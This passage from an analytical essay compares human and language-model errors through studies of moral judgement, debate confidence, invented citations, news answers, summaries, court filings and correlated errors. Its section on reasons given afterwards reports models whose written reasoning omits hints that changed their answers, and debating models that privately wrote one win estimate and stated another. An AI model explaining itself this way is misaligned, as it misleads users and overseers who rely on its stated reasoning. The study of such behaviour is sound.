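$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)N}$$

If $p$ is 0.7 for the man and 0.3 for the woman, $D$ is 50 percent and $N$ is 5 percent, this comes to 96 percent for him and 81 percent for her, so Person X is right. But if nurses never perform surgery, $N$ is zero and the answer is 100 percent for both, whatever $p$ is, so Person X is wrong.

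In a separate experiment, Vitali and Banaji asked the models for these figures. In at least 99 percent of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, while people estimated that a few do. Calling Person X inaccurate was therefore correct on the models' assumptions but inconsistent on most people's.

This doesn't explain why the models also gave the lowest or nearly the lowest marks for fairness. Vitali and Banaji consider whether the models had learned to treat claims about gender as taboo, but reply that the contradiction remains whatever caused it. If the models' figures remove most of the contradiction, the rest fits the taboo quite well. People condemned Person X less for saying the same about butchers or construction workers, but the models condemned these statements just as strongly, as they would if they applied a rule without regard to the case.

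A cleaner test would have the model judge the same statement twice, once presented as its own and once as Person X's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did something similar with exam answers, but nobody seems to have done it with moral judgements.

### Arguing for a side

Debates come closer to the accident experiments, because each side has a reason to think well of its case. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates on policy questions among ten models. Each debate had three rounds, and each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 after every speech it gave.

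If one side of a debate has a 70 percent chance of winning, the other has a 30 percent chance, so accurate estimates from the two sides must average 50 percent. Researchers can therefore detect overconfidence without deciding who won, which was useful because the AI judges often disagreed. The models' estimates of their own chances of winning averaged 73 percent after the first speech and 83 percent after the last. In 62 percent of the debates, both models' final estimates were 75 percent or higher.

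| Opponent and information | After first speech | After last speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 73% | 83% |
| An identical copy | 64% | 75% |
| An identical copy, with the chance of winning given as 50% | 50% | 57% |

A model that debates its own copy has no grounds for expecting to win, but a fairly simple mechanism could raise its confidence. Each model gave its estimate just after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so the latest and most prominent argument in front of it was always its own. The models evidently didn't allow for the reply still to come, as a careful debater would, but they could make this mistake without any motivation to win.

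The remedy that worked best was telling models to consider why their opponent might win. When Prasad and Nguyen did this, confidence rose by 3 points over the debate instead of 10 or 11. The remedy resembles listing the weaknesses of one's own case, which helped in the accident experiments.

People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 percent on average, somewhat below the models' opening figure against other models. The debaters' estimates varied much more from one debate to the next, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models. Some of that variation may reflect real knowledge of who was likely to win. However, the two groups debated under different conditions, and the researchers asked the models to think of their estimates as bets in dollars, which isn't quite the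 same as asking for a probability.

Human debaters overrate their chances, and they also come to favour the side they are assigned. In a 2022 study of international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele found that debaters' beliefs about relevant facts moved toward the side they had to argue, as did their confidence in that side's case. Neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the payment for accurate answers removed the effect. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, perhaps because experienced debaters are used to switching sides.

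Prasad and Nguyen asked models only who would win. A model could overrate its chances without changing its estimate of any fact about the policy, so their experiment doesn't show that models persuade themselves as people do. There is currently stronger evidence that arguing for a side changes factual beliefs in people than in models.

### Reasons invented afterwards

For people, at least, the reasons given with an answer are a doubtful guide to what drove it. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misreported the causes of their own behaviour. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

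People will even explain choices they didn't make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had 120 people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then say why. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. The participants noticed the switch in no more than about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they justified the choice as if it were their own, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

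In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found a close counterpart to the stocking study in language models. They gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A, then a new question for which it wasn't. The models often switched to A and wrote a plausible argument for it, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Reasoning models disclose such influences somewhat more often, but still usually leave them out. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

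In the debates, too, some models wrote one estimate of their chances of winning in their private reasoning and then stated a different one. When the reasoning contained a number, this happened 9 percent of the time against other models and 20 percent of the time when the opponent could see the estimate.

An explanation that leaves out the real cause is not in itself a sign of motive. The shoppers had no reason to want the stockings on the right, and a model has no evident reason to want option A. But because explanations can omit the real cause, a user can't rule out bias in a person's or a model's advice by checking that the reasoning sounds fair. A model is easier to test, because anyone can ask it the question again without the hint. Nisbett and Wilson could tell from the totals that position had mattered, but they couldn't make an individual shopper forget the first choice and choose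 again with the stockings in a different order.

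## How serious the errors are and how easily they are noticed

Repeating a question without the hint takes time, and most users have no reason to try it. Errors that nobody looks for do their full harm. A simple formula separates how often an adviser errs from how much harm follows:

$$\text{expected uncaught loss} = e \times (1-d) \times c$$

Here $e$ is the error rate, $d$ is the chance that someone catches an error before it does damage, and $c$ is the harm an uncaught error does. Suppose a person errs 5 percent of the time and a model 2 percent, but colleagues catch 80 percent of the person's errors and only 30 percent of the model's.

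| Per 1,000 answers | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 20 |
| Caught | 40 | 6 |
| Uncaught | 10 | 14 |

The model makes errors less than half as often as the person, but 1.4 percent of its answers contain an uncaught error, compared with 1.0 percent of the person's. If all uncaught errors are equally harmful, the model does more harm. The two would do equal harm if colleagues caught half of the model's errors.

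The formula treats a caught error as harmless, but someone has to find it and fix it. If that work is more than about 12 percent as bad as letting the error through, the person becomes the worse adviser, because the person's advice has 40 errors to fix and the model's has 6. The comparison therefore depends on how easily people notice errors and how much work checking takes, which researchers measure far less often than error rates.

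### Mistakes that nobody expects

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders give a reason to expect people to miss a model's errors. They argue that life teaches us where people go wrong. Human mistakes come at the edges of what people know, occur in clusters, and get worse with tiredness. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may well say that she doesn't know calculus. Over centuries, people have built safeguards against these mistakes. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb before an operation.

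Schneier and Sanders think a language model's mistakes differ from people's more in their "weirdness" than in their frequency or severity. They say the mistakes come at seemingly random times, don't cluster around topics, and are stated as confidently as correct answers. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

The essay reports no measurements, and the claim about clustering is too strong. Language models can make more errors on obscure topics, much as people seem to. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for references on mental health. It invented 6 percent of those on major depression but 28 to 29 percent of those on less familiar disorders. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch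 (2026) found that 4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links led nowhere on mathematics questions, compared with 17 percent on medical questions.

The claim about confidence holds for some models and tasks, but not in general. On reasoning problems, o1's and GPT-4o's confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People don't reliably show when they don't know something either, as the physicians' confidence on hard cases shows.

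Schneier and Sanders's point about unexpected combinations of ability is better supported. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 beat the average senior resident on an orthopaedic exam, yet invented or misrepresented a third of the references it gave, whether or not the answer was right. An examiner who saw a human candidate get that score would not think to check the references.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) ran the most direct test of whether people can predict a model's failures. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They then trained a small program on almost 19,000 of these responses to predict people's revised estimates, and compared its predictions with the actual performance of eight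 models.

The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. Someone who always said "50 percent" would score 0.5. In the second column below, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, as they might for a user who would act only when nearly certain.

| | Equal weight | Wrong answers weigh 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
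| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, had the best score in the first column and the worst in the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models when mistakes have serious consequences. But the scores in the second column hardly vary, and their low level is more informative than the ranking. A score near 0.38 means that, whichever the model, people would have given roughly a 60 percent chance of success to questions it then got wrong. Llama 2, for example, once correctly tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem.

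These models are all several generations old, and the survey questions were about unnamed, hypothetical models, so regular users might predict failures better. Participants also didn't predict where other people would fail, so the study supports the claim that model errors surprise us, but not that they surprise us more than human errors do.

People make bizarre mistakes too. Schneier and Sanders argue that such mistakes are rare, often point to a more serious problem, and tend to keep a person out of decision-making positions, but their own examples weaken this argument. A surgeon can operate on the wrong leg in a procedure she knows well, and hospital staff count instruments after surgery because competent people leave them inside patients. These mistakes are as strange as most chatbot errors, but hospitals have seen them often enough to know where to check for them.

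So part of the weirdness may be unfamiliarity, which should fade as people learn what models get wrong. It may fade slowly, though, because developers often replace their models, and experience with one can mislead a user about the next.

### References

References are easier to compare than most work because anyone can check whether they exist and what they contain. People often get them wrong. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of quotations in medical papers misrepresented their source in some way, and 11.9 percent did so seriously. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* recalculated the rate with a different counting method and got a lower figure. The information scientist Jodi Schneider quotes a speech in which Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, put the rate at 17 percent.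 Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covered 46 studies and 32,000 quotations, and a summary for the Peer Review Congress reports no evidence of recent improvement.

Most studies of language models instead count citations of works that don't exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked three databases for 69,557 references that ten models had produced without using search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers 300 references on neurocritical care from three newer models, and *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 on orthopaedics. The table adds the Halluhard result for Claude Opus 4.5 from the first section.

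| Who cited | Fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of medical papers | Source misrepresented | 25.4% |
| Authors of medical papers | Source seriously misrepresented | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | Source doesn't support the claim | 29.5% |
| GPT-5, exam answers | Source invented or misrepresented | about 33% |
| ChatGPT-5 | Source invented | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 | Source invented | 28.3% |
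| GPT-5-mini without search | Source not found | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 without search | Source not found | 56.8% |

Only the first three rows measure roughly the same thing. In those rows, the best model in the Halluhard test looks a little worse than people. But Halluhard's questions are hard by design, while the medical authors chose what to write about.

Inventing sources is much more typical of models than of people, but people have done it too. Long before chatbots, Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary".

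Newer models don't always invent fewer references. In Naser's tests, the rate fell from 45.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 percent for Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably too high, because 8 of 75 supposedly invented references that were checked turned out to be real. Naser also left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models. ChatGPT-5's 7.1 percent is barely below the 7.9 percent that an earlier study found for GPT-4o mini, although the two studies used different questions and search settings.

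Models do far better on questions about particular research papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not invent or distort anything in 75 answers, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano invented or distorted something 7 times. Even with none in 75 answers, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 4 percent.

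A more basic mismatch is that the human figures come from published papers, so they count only the errors that co-authors, reviewers and editors missed, while the model figures come from output that nobody had checked. In terms of the formula, studies of people measure $e(1-d)$ and studies of models measure $e$.

A better comparison would use the invented references that remain in published papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Because databases miss some real works, the researchers took the share of references missing before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27 percent of references in a large archive of biomedical journal articles and 1.91 percent in a collection of social science and law preprints, which are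 papers posted before peer review.

On these figures, a reference in a published medical paper is over 40 times as likely to seriously misrepresent its source as to be invented by a model. Such misquotation was a problem before language models existed. The comparison doesn't show that models are safer per reference, because nobody knows how many references authors took from a model.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how often the invented references are caught. About 79 percent of those submitted to arXiv, a preprint site, got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. When biology preprints containing invented references later appeared in journals, 85 percent of those references remained. So $d$ was about 0.21 at arXiv and 0.15 at the journals, lower than the 0.30 in the made-up example.

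Estimates of the number of fake references differ widely. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fake references among 97.1 million, over slightly more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for biomedical journals in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* team counted individual references that they couldn't find in any database, whereas Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from the excess, which could include other kinds of bad reference that became more common after 2022. Both found a steep rise. Practical Neurology reports that the audit found a fake reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026.

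Fake references are hard to spot by eye. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* reports the *Lancet* team's observation that these references may have the correct format, fit the topic, name real researchers and carry plausible dates. But a suspicious reader can expose one with a single search. The typical human error, citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim, is harder to detect because someone has to read the paper.

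### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports on a test that 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries ran with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). In June and July 2025, their journalists graded over 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with sourcing. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, and each of the others in less than 25 percent. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says that 20 percent of the answers had major accuracy errors, such as invented or outdated details.

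Newspapers make many mistakes too. In a 2005 study by the journalism researcher Scott Maier, people who had been sources for stories in 14 American newspapers checked those stories and found errors in 61 percent. In a later study, Maier found that newspapers printed corrections for fewer than 2 percent of stories with factual errors. Editors may have fixed many other mistakes before publication.

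The figure most comparable to Maier's 61 percent is the 81 percent of AI answers that had at least a minor problem, from ASIS International, but the two measures differ a good deal. Maier's sources knew the events at first hand and could object to matters of emphasis. The broadcasters' journalists were grading products that compete with their employers for an audience. A newspaper story also usually contains more claims than a chatbot's answer, so it has more chances to err. An assistant that draws on news stories can repeat their mistakes and add its own, so there is some reason to expect it to be less accurate than its sources, but these numbers don't measure by how much.

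On questions about BBC coverage, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier test to 37 percent. All four assistants now use newer models, so the 45 percent figure is best treated as a measure of how they performed in mid-2025.

### Summaries of research

Research summaries allow a closer comparison, because people and models can summarise the same articles. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the source's. A summary might apply a result to a whole group instead of the study's participants, change "reduced" to "reduces", or turn a finding into a recommendation.

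For 100 medical articles, the comparison also included summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, where experts summarise new research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which means that broad conclusions were more common in the models' summaries, but by a factor of less than 4.85. For example, if 20 percent of the experts' summaries had one, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.85 gives a rate of about 55 percent for the models, less than three times as high.

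Peters and Chin-Yee compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with expert summarisers, but didn't include Claude in that comparison. In a separate test on abstracts, summaries by three versions of Claude didn't differ reliably from the original texts. So some popular models were worse than expert summarisers, and the choice of model mattered a great deal.

It is less clear how much harm these summaries do. Peters and Chin-Yee counted changing "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralisation, and they didn't assess whether the broader claims were warranted. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. That objection is fair for a change of tense, but it is a weaker defence of Llama 3.3, which wrote that the drug dulaglutide is effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial had compared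 two weekly doses with a placebo for 26 weeks. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell that these limits are missing, whether a person or a model left them out.

Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. Most of the newer models in the study also overgeneralised more than the older ones. But the tests ended in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of those models.

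More recently, Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reported that experts preferred literature reviews by OpenScholar, a specialised system designed to avoid hallucinations, to those by doctoral students and postdocs. But this preference doesn't show that OpenScholar's reviews were more accurate, and a broad, confident conclusion might even make a review more appealing.

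### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers were caught submitting a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge attached one of the fake cases to his opinion as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then took in the text of that case and added links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. The databases had missed a fake that the court had already identified, though they removed it within days.

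The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 in December 2025, with about 90 percent of the decisions from 2025. The total had reached 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). UNC Law Library counts 1,058 American cases, about 60 percent of them from people representing themselves and 40 percent from lawyers.

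These totals can't give an error rate because they count only the errors that someone caught, which is the number of AI-assisted filings multiplied by $e$ and by $d$. More AI use by lawyers or more careful checking by judges would raise the total, even if the models were improving. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that its list leaves out the wider set of fake citations that no court has addressed. The filings also can seldom be used to compare versions of a model, since many decisions don't establish which version the writer used.

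There is also no comparable count of human errors. Lawyers misstated real cases long before ChatGPT, but nobody keeps a worldwide list of those errors. And every invented case in a filing is partly a human error, because whoever signed the filing failed to look the case up.

Courts are probably better than journals at catching invented sources, since an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check them. But an invented source that goes unnoticed does more harm in court, because a fake precedent can directly affect whether someone wins a case, whereas a fake reference in a long bibliography may mislead nobody.

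### What search and checking tools remove

The strongest practical reply to all this is that software can catch many of these errors. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool, only 83 lines of code long, that tests whether a link works and, if it doesn't, whether the Internet Archive ever saved a copy of the page. The models could use it to correct their answers before finishing. Dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the paper also classes 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is inconsistent with only 0.6 percent being dead.

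A link-checking tool helps only if the model can use it. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5 percent of its final links still didn't work. Web search alone is less effective than checking the links afterwards. In the same study, 3 to 13 percent of the links from models that could search the web were probably invented. The highest rate came from Gemini's deep research mode, which runs many searches to write a long report. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools with search still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time.

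A working link also shows only that a page exists, not that it supports the claim. Someone has to read the page to check that, or use another model, which may also make mistakes.

Tools that remove obvious errors can therefore help less than their results suggest. In the example at the start of this section, the model made 20 errors per 1,000 answers and colleagues caught 6. If software removes those 6, the error rate falls from 2 to 1.4 percent, but the same 14 errors still reach the user, so the software only saves the colleagues some time. A checker reduces the harm from uncaught errors only by finding errors that people would have missed. The link checker probably does this, since many fake references get past moderators and reviewers.

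## Shared errors and the means of correcting them

A second opinion can catch mistakes of judgment that a link checker can't, provided the second adviser doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Someone who gets the same answer from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will feel surer of it than if she had asked only one. How much surer she should be depends on how often all three give the same wrong answer.

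### Why independent errors cancel

In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest at a fair to guess the dressed weight of an ox. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, recount that the median of nearly 800 guesses was only nine pounds off. Some visitors guessed too high and others too low, so their errors offset each other. If they had all copied the same wrong weight from a sign, the median would have been as wrong as any single guess.

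Suppose $n$ judges are equally accurate, the variance of each judge's error is $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the error in their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With independent errors, $r$ is 0 and this is just $\sigma^2/n$. Judges with correlated errors therefore do only as well as a smaller number of independent ones:

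$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges are worth | 30 judges are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The limit is $1/r$, however many judges there are. The formula also leaves out any constant bias, because correlation doesn't depend on the average error. If every judge overestimates every risk by 10 points, their errors can have a correlation of zero, and averaging their estimates will still leave the 10-point error.

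### Whether models share more errors than people

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, the models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

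Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options. Suppose one option attracts 75 percent of the wrong answers to each question and the other two attract 12.5 percent each. Two judges who err independently will then agree 59 percent of the time when both are wrong ($0.75^2 + 2 \times 0.125^2$). Tempting options also lead people to the same wrong answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report how often two people agree when both are wrong. The only human comparison they cite is a study of creative tasks, in which models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. An exam board could probably calculate the human rate from old answer sheets. Mistakes in the answer key may also inflate the result for the best models, because two models that give the same correct answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

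*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) does compare models with humans. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro writes that the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, and that the models' is three to five times as high.

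Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every judge's error on a question contains the same outcome. Take events that really are as unpredictable as a coin toss, and two forecasters who each say 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and the noise a variance of 0.0225, so the correlation between their errors is

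$$r = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.0225} \approx 0.92$$

These forecasters have no misconception in common, yet by this measure they look more alike than Spiro's models.

The human range probably comes from estimates of quantities rather than forecasts of events. Spiro takes it from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, whose 2012 manuscript on the same subject uses estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and interest rates. A good judge can get close to the true value of a quantity, but a forecaster who rightly gives an event a probability of 0.5 is always off by 0.5, because the outcome is scored as 0 or 1. People answering Spiro's 568 questions would be scored against the same outcomes as one another, as the models were, so their errors would probably correlate well above 0.3.

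The shared outcomes don't explain all of the 0.77. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, so outcomes that nobody could foresee account for at most about 0.084 of the average squared error. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.16, so if the models had shared only the unforeseeable part, their errors could have had a correlation of at most about 0.5. The models must also have misjudged many of the same questions in the same direction, perhaps partly because they lacked news that the Metaculus users had read.

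Estimates of quantities avoid much of this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 answers from different models provide as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of them provide as much information as about 1.1 independent answers.

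The benefit of averaging people's estimates gives a crude figure for how correlated human errors are. Mannes and colleagues used 40 laboratory data sets, with almost 1,400 participants, and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The average estimate had 37 percent less error than the typical individual in the laboratory, but only 21 percent less among the economists. In a large group of equally good judges whose errors have correlation $r$, averaging shrinks the typical error to about $\sqrt{r}$ of its size. The gains therefore imply correlations of roughly 0.4 and 0.6, if $r$ also counts any bias that all the judges share. On this estimate, averaging any number of such economists reduces error less than averaging two independent ones would. The tasks differ from those the small models did, but the figures give little support to a three- to fivefold gap.

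*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared models' labels with the full spread of labels that people had given the same items, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The combined labels of 32 models came about as close to that spread as the labels of two to four randomly chosen people. By another measure, based on how varied the models' errors were, the panel was worth four to six people. The result shows that many models are a poor substitute for a varied group of people. But because the human labels define the right answer, a misconception that everyone shares would not count as an error, so the study can't show that people share fewer factual mistakes than models do.

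Spiro suggests that models share errors because they learned them from people. The models were too ready to expect a "yes" on largely the same subjects as Metaculus users had been before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories of question. The correlation falls to 0.55 without the technology category, which had only 16 questions from that period. If, by chance, few of those 16 events happened, people and models would both look too optimistic. Spiro's explanation is plausible, given what models train on, but this is weak evidence for it.

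Language models clearly share many errors, but nobody has yet shown with a sound measure that they share several times as many as people do.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

A popular model can make people's errors more alike even if it improves each person's judgment. Suppose several doctors and a model each estimate a risk, and their errors are all independent with variance 1. Each doctor then averages her estimate with the model's.

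| Doctors in the group | Variance of the group's average error without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Each doctor is right to consult the model, since it halves the variance of her own error. But when all ten doctors in a group consult it, the error variance of their average estimate almost triples, because the model's error is in every estimate and doesn't average out. Real doctors learn from the same textbooks, so their errors would cancel less well even without the model, and the loss would be smaller.

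*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) discusses how shared errors affect someone who needs only one "yes", such as a loan applicant. If five banks each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing her, and their errors are independent, all five will refuse her in one case in 100,000. If they use the same model, all five will refuse her in one case in ten.

Using different models doesn't necessarily help if they learned from the same data. Suppose the applicant belongs to a group that makes up one person in 1,000, and the banks' models all learned from the same 1,000 records. There is a 37 percent chance that the records include nobody from her group, and then none of the models has any evidence that people like her repay their loans. Training more models on those records won't fix that, but with five times as many records, the chance of missing her group falls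 below 1 percent.

Kim and colleagues simulated something similar with job applications. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random. This difference doesn't measure shared error, though, because the firms were all filling the same job. If they had all ranked the applicants perfectly, they would have interviewed the same quarter, and 75 percent would have got no interview.

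Spiro also looked for signs that models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. After allowing for the crowd's and the models' forecasts both moving toward the truth, Spiro found no reliable movement of the crowd's forecasts toward the models'. With so few questions, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated.

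### Getting more from a panel of models

Adding more models does little to correct shared errors. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), panels of models that grade other models' work gain almost nothing beyond five members, and no way of weighting their votes makes up for the correlation between their errors. Weighting helped more in forecasting. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) fitted weights for 15 models on older questions and tested them on 94 that had resolved after all the models' training ended. The weighted forecasts had better Brier scores than any single model, though a prediction market was still more accurate. Weights can favour the better models and offset a known bias, but they can't add information that none of the models has.

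Choosing models that err differently works better. In a forecasting tournament that *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) analyses, Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own but the hardest to replace in the group, because its forecasts were less like the others'. Li and colleagues made panels more varied and slightly more accurate by swapping one or two of the strongest models for weaker ones.

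### How people correct one another

People can also try to correct errors by arguing with each other. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them. On this view, people make lazy, one-sided cases for their own opinions but examine other people's arguments carefully, so a group whose members disagree can correct errors that each member would miss alone.

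There is good evidence that people can correct some of one another's reasoning errors. Working alone, about one person in ten solves a well-known logic puzzle about four cards, but when David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to small groups in 1998, about three quarters of the groups solved it. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues showed people one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't recognize the argument as their own rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

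The card puzzle has an answer that people recognise once someone explains it. Mannes and colleagues point out that questions like this are probably rare in organisations, and that groups often defer to whoever is most confident or talks the most. When people already agree, as members of one political party might, there may be nobody to object. People also tend to undervalue averaging. In one experiment, participants could rely on either one economist's forecast or the average of eleven economists' forecasts. They chose a single economist 80 percent of the time, although the average was more accurate than all but three of the eleven.

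Debate among models also seems to help only when the models disagree. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which deliberation improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups made up of copies of one model.

When people have opposed interests, their biases can offset each other. If the roles of plaintiff and defendant in the accident experiments pushed students' predictions equally far in opposite directions, a judge could remove the bias by averaging the two sides' predictions. If only one side was biased, averaging would halve the bias. A chat with a single model has no such opponent unless the user asks another model, or a person, to argue the other side.

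Courts and journals organise this kind of opposition, but they don't reliably catch errors that a whole profession shares. In 2015 the FBI acknowledged that 26 of its 28 hair examiners had overstated what a match under the microscope could prove, in testimony or reports going back decades. The examiners had learned the same method, and defence lawyers had seldom been able to challenge it. Peer review has a similar weakness because reviewers usually come from the author's own field. Reviewers also miss errors they could have caught. In a 2008 study by Sara Schroter and colleagues, they found on average fewer than three of the nine major errors planted in papers.

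Personal liability gives people a reason to check their work, but victims rarely enforce it. Russell Localio and colleagues estimated in 1991 that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligent care in New York hospitals filed a malpractice claim. The threat of a lawsuit may still make doctors more careful, though it can also lead them to order unnecessary tests.

Some ways of correcting errors clearly work, though few professions use any as systematic as those of the Good Judgment Project. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that the project beat the simple average of the crowd by training its volunteers, having them work in teams and prediction markets, putting the best forecasters together, and weighting their forecasts.

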